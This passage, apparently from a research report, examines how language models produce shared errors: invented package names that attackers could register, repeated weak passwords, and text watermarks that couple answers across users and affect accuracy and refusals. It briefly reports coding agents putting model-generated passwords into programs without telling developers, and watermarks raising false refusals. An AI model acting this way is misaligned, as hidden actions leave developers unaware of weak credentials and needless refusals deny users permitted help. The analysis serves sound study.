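Wu and colleagues also varied temperature and top-p. Higher settings narrowed the gap with human reviewers, but much of the text became incoherent before the gap could close. At a temperature of 1.5 with no top-p limit, only about half of Llama 2 Chat's reviews passed a basic test of fluency.

Raising the temperature is an imprecise way to add variety because it affects every token, not just the few on which the content depends. Suppose a review's tone depends on a single word, and the model gives "loved" a probability of 99% and "hated" 1%. Under the softmax formula, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only lowers "loved" to 95.5%, so nearly all the reviews are still positive. Meanwhile, the higher temperature makes unlikely choices more common at every other word, and these add up over a few hundred words.

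In a second task, Wu and colleagues studied programs that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote for 100 easy competition problems. The models' programs used a narrower range of algorithms than human programs but were more than twice as likely to be correct. Wu and colleagues worried that similar code could give many companies the same security holes, but they did not measure this.

### Invented package names

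Later studies of AI-written code did find a shared weakness. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Usually the installation fails and the programmer looks for another package. But almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name, so an attacker could publish malicious code under the name the model recommended.

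This error is dangerous because it repeats across outputs. If a model gives the same invented name to thousands of users, an attacker could use that name to reach all of them, though a name invented only once would be of little use.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. According to the security company Socket, 43% of the invented names came back every time. That figure applies only to prompts that had already produced an invented name, but on those prompts the mistake was often a high-probability output, so separate random draws offer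 little protection against repeating it.

Of the invented package names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Newer models overlap more than this suggests. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 names in total, and all five produced 104 of them.

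Those 104 names are less than 5% of the list, but they account for about 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package. They appeared 26 times each on average, compared with fewer than two for the other names. This may explain the more reassuring conclusion of *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which used requests from real users and found that newer models invent fewer packages and tend to make one-off mistakes instead of all inventing the same name. Most of Churilov's names are also rare, and the risk lies in the few common ones.

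Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name. More than half of the 104 invented names differ from a real package's name by one character. The counts are not enough to calculate a failure correlation, because two models may have invented the same name in response to different prompts.

So far there is little sign of large-scale abuse. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov could not tell how many of the others came from attackers rather than from researchers or defenders who wanted to keep the names out of use.

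Changes at inference can make this error more or less common. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several methods on eight models, some of them very small. With the default settings, 24.7% of the recommended Python packages did not exist. Retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt, lowered the rate to 11.5%. A decoding method called DoLa raised it to 32.3%.

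Greedy decoding lowered the rate to 19.3%, but it always takes the most likely token, so everyone who sends a given prompt should get the same answer. A prompt that produces an invented name 20% of the time under ordinary sampling affects one user in five, whereas under greedy decoding it affects all of them or none. Greedy decoding can therefore reduce the number of errors averaged over many prompts while making the remaining errors more correlated across users.

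*PackMonitor* (2026) describes a more direct remedy, which monitors package names during decoding and aims to eliminate invented ones. Such a check depends on its list of real packages. If the list includes everything in a public registry, the check will also accept an invented name that an attacker has registered, for every customer at once.

### Predictable passwords

A password that looks strong can be weak solely because the model also gives it to other people, whereas an invented package name is wrong even if only one person receives it. *Vibe Password Generation*, which the cybersecurity company Irregular published in February 2026, reports that the latest GPT, Claude and Gemini models all produced weak passwords that looked strong.

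In one test, 50 requests to Claude produced only 30 different passwords, and one of them appeared 18 times, according to ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn*. TechSpot identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. At that rate, two users who made the same request would receive identical passwords about one time in eight. The small sample makes the most common password's true share uncertain, but it is probably at least 24%.

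Differences between users' prompts limit many shared flaws, but they give less protection here because requests for a strong password are much alike. Some users also get a password from the model without asking for one. Irregular found that coding agents, which write and run software for users, sometimes put a model-generated password into a program without telling the developer.

Ordinary password software avoids the problem by choosing each character with a random number generator. VPNCentral's *LLM-Generated Passwords Show Predictability, Repetition, and Low Entropy Flaws* puts the entropy of a random 16-character password at 98 bits and that of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords at 27 bits. Even 27 bits is too high, because 18 of Claude's 50 passwords were identical. An entropy of 27 bits corresponds to a choice among about 134 million equally likely passwords, and 50 such choices would contain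 a repeat only about once in 100,000 tries.

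## Does a text watermark make different users receive the same answer?

Separate random draws normally give people different answers to the same request, unless the model is nearly certain of one. Some watermarks replace those draws with numbers calculated from a secret key and the last few tokens. If the key and those tokens are the same for two people, the numbers are too, so both people can receive the same answer, including the same wrong answer.

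### Three ways to mark a text

The main designs all rely on a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the watermark key but is always the same for the same inputs. Raschka (2026) illustrates this with a model that could continue "The weather today is cold and" with either "grey" or "overcast". The sampler always picks "overcast" with a random seed of 42 and "grey" with a seed of 99. A watermark takes its seed from the key and the preceding tokens.

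The green-list watermark uses the pseudorandom numbers to put about half of the vocabulary on a green list at each step and adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. In the earlier soup example, "hot", "cold" and "purple" had probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If only "cold" is green and the bonus is 2, "cold" rises to 70.5%, "hot" falls to 25.9% and "purple" to 3.5%. The sampler then draws a token at random as usual. A detector with the key checks a text by counting its green tokens, because a watermarked text contains more of them than chance would produce.

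The Gumbel-max watermark does away with the draw. The function gives every token v a number R(v) between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the largest value of

R(v)^(1/p(v))

where p(v) is the token's probability. Suppose R is 0.5 for "hot", 0.9 for "cold" and 0.6 for "purple". The three values are then 0.35, 0.65 and 0.003, so the sampler writes "cold". The exponent handicaps unlikely tokens by exactly the right amount: over all possible values of R, "hot" wins 66.5% of the time, as it would in an ordinary draw. But once the key is fixed, nothing random remains. The detector recalculates R for each token in a text and checks whether the values are suspiciously high.

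SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, holds a tournament. The system draws candidate tokens from the next-token distribution and pairs them off. In each round the function gives every token a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners meet in the next round with new zeros and ones. Thirty rounds would need about a billion candidates, so in practice software calculates the winner's probabilities directly. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks*, give the formula for one round:

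new p(v) = p(v) × (1 + g(v) − G)

Here g(v) is the 0 or 1 assigned to token v, and G is the total probability of all tokens with a 1. If only "cold" has a 1, the round raises the probability of "cold" to 43.0% and lowers "hot" to 50.2% and "purple" to 6.8%. Each later round reweights the previous round's probabilities, and the system draws a token at random using the probabilities from the last round.

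Only Gumbel-max is fully deterministic for a fixed key and prompt, but the tournament comes close because one token usually has nearly all the probability after many rounds. The table applies the three rules to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Two independent draws would pick the same token 52% of the time.

| Watermark | Is the final choice random? | Chance that two people at the same point get the same token |
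|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 52% |
| Green list, bonus of 2 | Yes | 65% |
| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds | Yes, but little randomness is left | about 97% |
| Gumbel-max | No | 100% |

### An unchanged average and a shared error

Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text are distortion-free, meaning that each token keeps its original probability when averaged over keys. The green list is not distortion-free. In the 60/40 example, its bonus lowers the likelier token's average probability to about 57%. But a provider normally uses one key, so its customers' answers are not averaged over keys, and a distortion-free watermark is not necessarily safer for them.

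Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 90% of the time, and 1,000 people send it in exactly the same words. Without a watermark, about 100 of them get a wrong answer, give or take ten. With Gumbel-max and one fixed key, they all get the same answer, which has a 90% chance of being right for everyone and a 10% chance of being wrong for everyone. The expected number of wrong answers is 100 in both cases, but the watermark raises the failure correlation ρ from 0 to 1, and the chance that a given pair of users both get a wrong answer from 1% to 10%.

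Greedy decoding would also give all 1,000 people the same answer, but if the right answer is a single token with a probability of 90%, they would all get it right. With Gumbel-max, there would be a 10% chance that they all get the same wrong answer.

Anthropic compares its watermark to a game of Monopoly in which the players use the digits of pi instead of dice, starting from a randomly chosen digit. The moves in any one game look as random as they would with dice, but two games that start from the same digit will have identical rolls. In a text watermark, the preceding words determine the place in the sequence, rather than a random choice.

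Researchers distinguish several strengths of the guarantee. The weakest covers each token separately but not a whole response, because when the same few words occur twice in a text, the function returns the same numbers, and the sampler may repeat its earlier choice and fall into a loop. A common remedy is to use the watermark only the first time a sequence of tokens occurs in a response and an ordinary random draw after that, which extends the guarantee to one complete response. A still stronger version requires several responses together to vary as independent, unwatermarked responses would, but the watermarks now in use do not offer it.

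Gloaguen and colleagues prove that the conflict extends beyond one design. If a watermark is constrained only in its average over keys, the most detectable version is always deterministic, because any randomness left in the final choice could have been used to carry the watermark's signal.

### Ten answers from one request

In *SOLO*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects people who ask a model the same question several times. They used vLLM, open-source software for running language models. Once an operator turns on vLLM's watermark, it applies Gumbel-max to every request that doesn't opt out. Its context is four tokens, so R depends on the key and the last four tokens of the response. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 600 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each request asked for ten responses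 at a temperature of 1.

Programs ask for several responses mainly to take a vote. The majority answer is usually more accurate than a single response, and a larger majority suggests that the answer is more likely to be right. To show how reliable that signal is, the last column of the table gives the chance that a question the model got right had a larger majority than one it got wrong, so 50% is no better than guessing. Each cell shows the result without the watermark, then with it.

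| Task | All ten responses identical | Majority answer correct | Majority size as an indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36% → 99.9% | 57.1% → 54.7% | 83% → 50% |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 2% → 88% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 87% → 52% |
| GSM8K | 0% → 8% | 92.8% → 90.7% | 89% → 82% |
| GSM8K in JSON format | 0% → 23% | 92.8% → 88.3% | 91% → 76% |

Short answers come out identical because all ten responses start from the same context. There are no earlier tokens at the start of a response, so vLLM fills the context with padding, and all ten responses use the same value of R for each candidate. They therefore begin with the same token, which gives them the same context for the second token, and so on. This continues until a sequence of four tokens repeats within the response and vLLM switches to a real random draw, which happens in few short answers. Without a watermark, the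 model's probabilities were already concentrated enough to produce ten identical responses 36% of the time. For a second model, Ministral-3-8B, the watermark raised the rate of identical responses from 5% to 99.6%.

The watermark removed the benefit of voting because it made errors coincide across responses, though individual answers were no less accurate on average. Across five models, a vote among ten unwatermarked responses was 5.5 percentage points more accurate on TriviaQA than a single response. With the fixed key, the vote was 6.1 points less accurate than the unwatermarked vote, which erased the gain. If every vote is unanimous, unanimity also can't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

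A watermark can also make picking the best of several responses less effective. With ten responses per question, the share of questions with at least one correct response fell by up to 21.9 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

On mathematics problems, the solutions usually differed in wording but still tended to be wrong together. Only 8% of requests returned ten identical texts, because a worked solution is long enough for some four-token sequence to repeat, and the solutions can diverge after the random draw that follows. The majority vote's accuracy fell by 2.1 points, almost as much as the 2.4 points for short TriviaQA answers. The relative increase in errors was larger than for TriviaQA, as the share of problems the vote got wrong rose from 7.2% to 9.3%.

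### Template funnels

Responses that have diverged can become synchronised again just before the answer. Models often introduce an answer with a stock phrase, such as "So the final answer is". If two responses both use that phrase, the four tokens before the answer are the same, so the watermark uses the same pseudorandom values to choose the answer's first token, whatever came earlier. Guo and colleagues call this a template funnel.

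In a test of the mechanism, an artificial model wrote 12 random tokens, then a fixed phrase, then one of three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With a watermark context of four tokens, a three-token phrase had almost no effect on how often answers agreed, but a four-token phrase made them agree every time.

This explains why two fixes don't work well. The first is to add a random string to each prompt. The string changes the model's probabilities slightly, but it isn't used to calculate R, which depends only on the response. With a random string in every prompt, 81% of short TriviaQA questions still produced ten identical answers. The second is a vLLM setting that also turns off the watermark wherever the context overlaps the prompt. This makes the start of each response random, and short answers became as varied as they were without the watermark. But when the model had to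 answer in JSON with the same field names every time, 91% of TriviaQA questions still produced ten identical responses.

A longer context makes accidental matches rarer. Guo and colleagues measured agreement as a share of the gap between independent answers and perfect agreement. With a very short answer marker and the vLLM setting on, the watermark closed 44% of that gap when the context was two tokens long, 28% at four tokens and 9% at eight. A longer context helps less when stock phrases are long enough to fill it. With longer markers that filled the eight-token context, the watermark closed between 15% and 19% of the gap.

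### How often two answers agree

Guo and colleagues also derive a formula for the agreement between two responses that reach the same decision with the same probabilities:

P(same answer) = S + c × k × (1 − S)

S is the chance that two independent answers would agree, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. For a choice that splits 60/40, S is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. c is the chance that the two responses reach the decision with the same context, as they do at a template funnel. If they do, k is the chance that they also use the same pseudorandom values. The table assumes the contexts always match, so c is 1.

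| Method | k | Chance of the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two keys, the second used 10% of the time | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Two keys, used equally | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| A random key for each response, from a pool of 16 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| A different key for every response | 0 | 0.52 |

If one of the two answers is wrong, the failure correlation ρ between the responses equals c × k, regardless of how likely the error is.

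The two-key rows describe TextSeal, Meta's watermark. Sander and colleagues wanted to keep the strong signal of Gumbel-max without its repetition, so TextSeal chooses randomly between two keys for every token, using the second key 10% of the time by default. Two responses then use the same key at a given token with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This is enough to separate longer responses, since the chance of using the same keys for 20 tokens in a row is about 2%. But at a template funnel, a single token decides the answer, so 82% of the coupling remains. Using the two keys equally often would still leave half of it.

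The artificial model closely matched these predictions, keeping 82.4% of the coupling at the default setting and 50.9% with equal use of the keys. Real answers kept somewhat less of the coupling, probably because many are several tokens long and each token is another chance to use different keys. On short TriviaQA questions, vLLM's version of the two-key method returned ten identical answers 69% of the time at the default setting and 59% with equal use, both far below 99.9% but well above the unwatermarked 36%.

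### The price of independence

A watermark that lets answers vary is usually harder to detect. The table below shows the main results from Guo and colleagues' comparison of several methods. The second column shows how much of the gap between independent answers and perfect agreement each method closed on TriviaQA, averaged over five models. The third shows the share of watermarked responses a detector caught while wrongly flagging 1% of unwatermarked ones, on GSM8K in JSON format with Qwen2.5-7B.

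| Method | Extra agreement | Responses detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, one fixed key | 85.4% | 51.6% |
| SynthID-Text, 30 rounds | 43.8% | 42.1% |
| GumbelSoft | 14.0% | 53.5% |
| Random key from a pool of 16 | 4.8% | 29.1% |
| Different key for each of ten responses | about 0 | 33.1% |
| Shared history of used contexts | about 0 | 28.6% |
| SOLO | about 0 | 37.1% |

Guo and colleagues used the simplest SynthID-Text detector, so their detection figure for the watermark is a lower bound. SynthID-Text's 43.8% shows that a watermark can make answers match even when it leaves the final choice random.

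GumbelSoft makes responses more varied and doesn't seem to weaken detection, but it has another drawback. Gumbel-max is equivalent to adding pseudorandom noise to every token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GumbelSoft*, instead chose the token by a random draw that favours high totals. They tested this by sending each of 20 prompts to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times and measuring self-BLEU, which is 1 if all the responses are identical and lower if they share fewer word sequences. Plain Gumbel-max scored 1.000. GumbelSoft scored 0.680 and remained just as detectable. Leaving 40% of the tokens unwatermarked gave similar variety (0.691), as did shifting the key by a random amount for each response (0.694), but both made detection noticeably less reliable.

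But GumbelSoft is no longer distortion-free, even for a single response. It also restores variety in wording more fully than independence between answers. Self-BLEU mostly reflects the many tokens that explain an answer, while a vote depends on the few that state it. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GumbelSoft still made TriviaQA answers agree too often for nearly every model.

Using a different key for each response makes the responses independent, but it also makes detection harder. The key behind a given text is unknown, so the detector has to try them all. Each try adds a chance of a false alarm, so the threshold for flagging a text must be higher. Wrongly flagging only 1% of texts requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above average with one key and 3.09 with ten.

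With a shared history, the system keeps a single key and records every context that any of the ten responses has used. If a second response reaches the same context, it gets an ordinary random draw. No pseudorandom value is used twice, so the responses are exactly as independent as unwatermarked ones. But responses to one prompt share many phrases, so with four-token contexts only 53% of positions carried the watermark. According to Guo and colleagues, Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text to allow a history over several responses but set it to cover only one, because a longer history weakens detection.

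They designed SOLO to watermark more of the text. It also keeps a history, but its context is the last two tokens plus two "anchor" tokens from further back, one from 3 to 12 tokens back and one from the 20 tokens before that range. Two responses now conflict only if they share the anchors as well as the last two tokens, which rarely happens once their reasoning has diverged. This raised the watermarked share from 53% to 68%. SOLO picks each anchor by its content rather than its exact distance, so inserting or deleting a word disrupts only about six positions, compared with 27 for anchors at fixed distances.

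In 21 of 26 combinations of model and task, SOLO detected significantly more responses than separate keys did, and in 20 it detected more than the plain history did. But in the comparison above, it detected 37.1% of responses, while the fixed key detected 51.6%. Guo and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

A fixed key can also correlate the detector's mistakes. Unwatermarked texts that share stock phrases receive the same pseudorandom values for those phrases, so an unlucky key raises all their scores together. In one group of tests, detectors set to flag 1% of unwatermarked responses actually flagged between 0.28% and 6.68%, depending on the method, the format and the key.

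Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar trade-off that also involves text quality. They took 100 questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations and had Llama 3.1 8B answer each one 100 times. To compare the watermarks fairly, they adjusted each one's strength until a detector caught 95% of the marked responses. The methods that kept the text closest to what the model would normally write, including Gumbel-max, produced the least variety. Methods that limit the distortion for each key, such as the green list, kept more variety but lowered the quality. A provider that chooses a watermark because readers can't see any loss of quality may therefore get less varied answers.

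### From one request to many users

All these measurements come from repeated samples of one prompt in a laboratory, and in the vLLM tests the ten responses belonged to a single request. Applying them to separate users is an inference, though a strong one when the prompts are identical. In vLLM's source code, the function that produces the pseudorandom values takes a key, the recent tokens and the ID numbers of the candidate tokens, none of which identifies a user or a request. Two people who send the same prompt to the same watermarked model should therefore receive the same text as often as two samples in one request do, which for short answers is almost always.

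SOLO would not prevent this, because its history covers one request, and Guo and colleagues state that separate requests still share the provider's key. If two users each ask for one response, both requests start with an empty history, and SOLO behaves like Gumbel-max with a longer context. Both users get the same words until a context repeats.

In the test of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier, two users who made the same request for a password would have received identical ones about one time in eight. With a Gumbel-max watermark and a fixed key, they would receive identical passwords nearly every time.

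None of this shows what users of a commercial assistant experience. The SynthID-Text design that Claude uses is not fully deterministic, and Anthropic's explanation does not cover what happens when two people send the same prompt. Anyone can check this roughly by sending the same short question in many new conversations. If the answers vary as much as they did before the watermark, the provider is not using plain Gumbel-max with one key.

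The effect on a whole service depends on how often prompts repeat. In the earlier example, the service gives a million answers a day and one in a thousand is wrong. If answers to identical prompts fail together, all others fail independently, and two users send each prompt, then the average failure correlation over all pairs of answers is one in a million, and the standard deviation of the daily number of failures rises from about 32 to 45. If 101 users send each prompt, it rises to about 318. Real traffic is surely less regular, with a few very common prompts and many unique ones, and only the provider can measure how often prompts repeat.

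People who want to know the same thing usually send different prompts. They word the question differently, each company that builds a product on a model adds its own system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), and a question in the middle of a conversation comes with everything said before it. These differences weaken the coupling because they change the model's probabilities and lead the responses into different words, so that the contexts stop matching. Users of the same app have the same system prompt, which makes them more exposed to the coupling than users of different apps.

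But a different prompt doesn't change the pseudorandom values. At the first token of a response, or just after a stock phrase, R is the same for everyone. Suppose the key sets R to 0.5 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "No". Under the Gumbel-max rule, the model will then write "Yes" only if it assigns "Yes" a probability above 76%. Another key would set a different cut-off, and averaged over keys, each answer is still chosen with the probability the model assigns it. With one key, though, the same cut-off applies to every user and every yes-or-no question answered at that point.

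If the probability of "Yes" is 60% for one user's prompt and 50% for another's, independent draws would give the two users the same answer half the time. With a shared cut-off, their answers differ only if the cut-off falls between 50% and 60%, so they agree 90% of the time. For decisions with any number of options, Guo and colleagues prove a lower bound on agreement, which is 82% in this case. The bound falls quickly as the probabilities move apart, and two users whose prompts lead to clearly different answers will still get different answers.

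The yes-or-no case is also inferred from the algorithm, and Guo and colleagues did not test it across different questions. If it holds, the users most at risk are those whose programs ask a model for one-word answers. A company that sorts thousands of applications with "Yes" or "No" would apply one accidental cut-off to all the doubtful ones, and so would every other customer whose answers begin the same way. The vLLM setting that leaves the first tokens unwatermarked would prevent this at the start of a response, but not after a stock phrase.

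Making answers independent across all users is harder than making ten responses independent. A history that covered every customer would soon contain most common four-token sequences, leaving few places where the watermark could be applied. A pool of 16 keys would reduce the failure correlation among people who ask the same question to 1/16. With the 1,000 people and the 10% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers would fall from 300 to about 76, compared with 9.5 if their answers were independent.

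The remaining option is to give each user a separate key. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) considers this as a first attempt but objects that a detector would have to check every key, which would be too slow for a service like ChatGPT, with a reported 180 million users. Checking that many keys would also make a watermark much harder to confirm, because the same correction that raised the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations for ten keys would raise it to about 6.5 for 180 million. With Gumbel-max, a user who repeated a question in a new conversation would still get the same answer, because the key would not have changed.

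## Does watermarking at scale add errors or a single point of failure?

Text watermarks moved from research into everyday products during 2026, mainly because a European law began to require them. The number of people a faulty watermark could affect depends on which companies use watermarks, in which countries, and whether they are on by default.

### Who watermarks text

Google started earliest. Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, writes that the company uses SynthID-Text in all its Gemini text models. (Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed the Gumbel-max watermark in 2022 while working with OpenAI, which decided against using it.)

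Anthropic announced its version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark covers Anthropic's apps, its API and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

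OpenAI set out its plans for watermarking text on October 5, 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It already marked images and audio with SynthID (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026), but it developed its own method, textGrain, for text. Eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex would get the watermark by default over the following weeks (Rijo, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, 2026). API customers anywhere can turn it on for certain models. A month later, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's website, could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

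Mistral and Meta have also published watermarking methods. Mistral, a French developer, described its watermark on December 2, 2026, in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. Meta's method is called TextSeal. Information Age lists Meta among the companies that agreed to the EU's rules, but it is unclear whether Meta's assistant watermarks its text.

| Company | Text watermark | Default | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
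| Google | SynthID-Text | On in Gemini | Its own |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | On worldwide | Its own |
| OpenAI | textGrain | On for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, off elsewhere | Its own |
| Mistral | Keyrings | Unclear | Several sets, one picked at random for each request |
| Meta | TextSeal | Unclear | Two, picked at random for each token |

Anthropic writes of "our key" in the singular, which suggests, but does not prove, that all Claude users share one.

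TextGrain limits how much a key can influence word choice. A Chinese newspaper report, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), gives a simplified example from Li Xiang, the method's first author. A model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over keys is still 50%. With any one key, two users who reach this point get the same word 58% of the time, compared with 50% for independent draws and 100% for Gumbel-max. If one of the words were an error, the failure correlation ρ would be 0.16. OpenAI can adjust the coupling by changing textGrain's budget for how much of the sampler's randomness the watermark may use.

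### What European law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to comply. A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to comply. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations have signed it.

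The law requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't specify a method. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) assessed existing methods against these four criteria and found none that met them all. The interoperability requirement could eventually favour a shared standard, but for now each company's detector recognises only text from that company's models, and 樊 reports no timetable for a common system.

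So far the law has led more companies to watermark text without requiring a single method, but their designs share many features. SynthID-Text, TextSeal and Keyrings all build on Aaronson's proposal, and textGrain also calculates its pseudorandom values from a key and the context. Template funnels, the stock phrases that bring separate responses back to the same pseudorandom values, could therefore affect all four to some degree.

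The EU rules exempt very short text, and in the vLLM tests a fixed key made very short answers the most alike. The exemption is hard to apply because the sampler must choose the first token before the answer's length is known.

### Errors about facts in the prompt

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, tested whether watermarks make models misreport facts. They gave a model a passage that contained the answer to a question, then generated one answer with a watermark and one without, using the same decoding settings. They repeated this for six watermarks:

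- the green list
- SWEET, a green list that skips tokens where the model is confident
- DiPmark, a distortion-free relative of the green list
- Gumbel-max
- GumbelSoft
- a SynthID-style tournament

Their measure is the share of answers that changed from right to wrong minus the share that changed from wrong to right. They subtract because ordinary random draws also differ. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, a second independent draw changes about 9% of the answers from right to wrong and another 9% from wrong to right, so the net change is about zero.

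Accuracy fell with all six watermarks, and it generally fell further when the watermark was easier to detect. With the green list, accuracy fell most for numbers and dates. The wrong answers could still read fluently, so a test of writing quality might miss them.

Ye and colleagues propose two ways a watermark could cause errors. Suppose the passage gives a meeting's date as May 12. The watermark may favour "21" over "12" when the model writes the date. Or, if the watermark has already led the model to write "session" instead of "meeting", the model may attend less to the part of the passage that contains the date.

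To isolate the second cause, the researchers switched the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. Attention to the relevant part of the passage still fell as the watermark in the preceding text became easier to detect. They also placed the same question first, second or third in a list of three. With a watermark, attention to the evidence was lower when the question came later, an effect that was much smaller in the unwatermarked model.

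They then tried a remedy for each cause. One leaves names, dates and numbers from the passage unwatermarked, and the other increases the model's attention to the relevant facts. Together, the remedies removed about 90% of the net loss, at a setting where the detector caught 90% of watermarked answers and wrongly flagged 1% of unwatermarked ones. This only partly supports the diagnosis, because the second remedy might also make an unwatermarked model more accurate.

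### More errors or shared errors

The experiment measures how often errors occur, but not whether they occur together. A green list could affect both. Suppose the model gives "12" a probability of 95% and "21" a probability of 5%. Each token has a 50% chance of being green, and green tokens get a bonus of 2.

| Green tokens | Share of keys | Chance of the wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Only "21" | 25% | 28.0% |
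| Both or neither | 50% | 5.0% |
| Only "12" | 25% | 0.7% |
| Average over keys | | 9.7% |

The average chance of an error nearly doubles. A fixed key also assigns the same row of the table to everyone whose output has the same words before the date, which gives a failure correlation of about 0.13. Gumbel-max would keep the average chance of an error at 5%, but 5% of keys would give all of them the wrong date.

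Anthropic's more reassuring explanation is that the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is required, as after "2 + 2 =". This is effectively true when one token holds nearly all the probability, because the watermark then has almost no influence. But the watermark doesn't distinguish factual choices from stylistic ones. If the model assigns similar probabilities to two dates, the watermark influences which one it outputs, just as it influences the choice between "grey" and "overcast".

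### How could an unbiased watermark reduce accuracy?

The results for the green list are easy to accept because it changes the next-token distribution even on average, whereas DiPmark, Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text do not. If a watermark preserves the probability of every complete response when averaged over keys, it also preserves average accuracy. The unwatermarked model would write "session" just as often, and its attention would drift just as often afterwards. Ye and colleagues note that these watermarks can still change individual token choices, but such changes should correct as many answers as they spoil.

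Their result must therefore have another explanation. The guarantee may not have held for complete responses, because the watermarks lacked the usual safeguard against repeated phrases. Repeated phrases build up as an answer gets longer, which would fit the finding that attention was lower for later questions.

Alternatively, the experiment may have used too few keys. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and stock phrases before the answers give them an average pairwise correlation of 0.05. Measured accuracy would then vary between keys with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the answers were independent. A single key could therefore produce a large drop or an equally large gain by chance. Ye and colleagues computed their error bars by resampling pairs of answers, which does not capture this variation if all the pairs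 share a key.

All three distortion-free methods lost accuracy, but this could have happened by chance. If each method independently had an even chance of getting a key that lowered its accuracy, all three would lose accuracy one time in eight.

An unlucky key would still matter to a provider's customers, since they might all be using it. This would be a correlated failure rather than a general rise in errors, and the provider could end it by changing the key. Repeating the experiment with many keys would separate the two harms. A drop in average performance across keys would mean that watermarking adds errors, and the spread between keys would show how strongly the errors are correlated.

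### Truthfulness and refusals

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, studied a wider range of behaviour in seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They compared text watermarked with the green list or Gumbel-max against unwatermarked text, mostly at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o mini graded the models' answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both watermarks lowered the scores, and the green list lowered them more.

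Watermarking's effect on safety varied between models. Verma and colleagues asked harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Phi-3-Mini's false refusals rose by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with Gumbel-max. Qwen2-7B's false refusals fell by 7.0% and 9.1% respectively, but its unsafe responses rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B barely changed their refusal rates but gave more unsafe responses. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe responses, apparently because it had become more likely to refuse in general rather than better at identifying dangerous requests.

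In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models' safety results were less sensitive to the green-list watermark but more sensitive to the Gumbel-max watermark.

The key may again explain why refusals rose by 43.5% under a watermark that should change nothing on average. A model often commits to a refusal in its first few tokens, for example by writing "I'm sorry" instead of "Sure". Chat software can place the same formatting tokens before every response, and if the watermark calculates its values from those tokens, it uses the same values at the start of every response. Depending on the key, those values could push borderline requests towards refusal or compliance throughout the test.

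This explanation is only an inference, and it is weakened by the fact that both watermarks made Phi-3-Mini refuse more often and Qwen2-7B less often. If the effect depended on the key, the two watermarks might easily have shifted the same model's refusals in opposite directions. But if the explanation is right, a provider's choice of key could make its assistant stricter or more permissive for millions of people at the same time.

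Verma and colleagues also report that stronger watermarks did more damage. For Gumbel-max, however, they varied the strength by changing the temperature, and a higher temperature can make answers worse even without a watermark.

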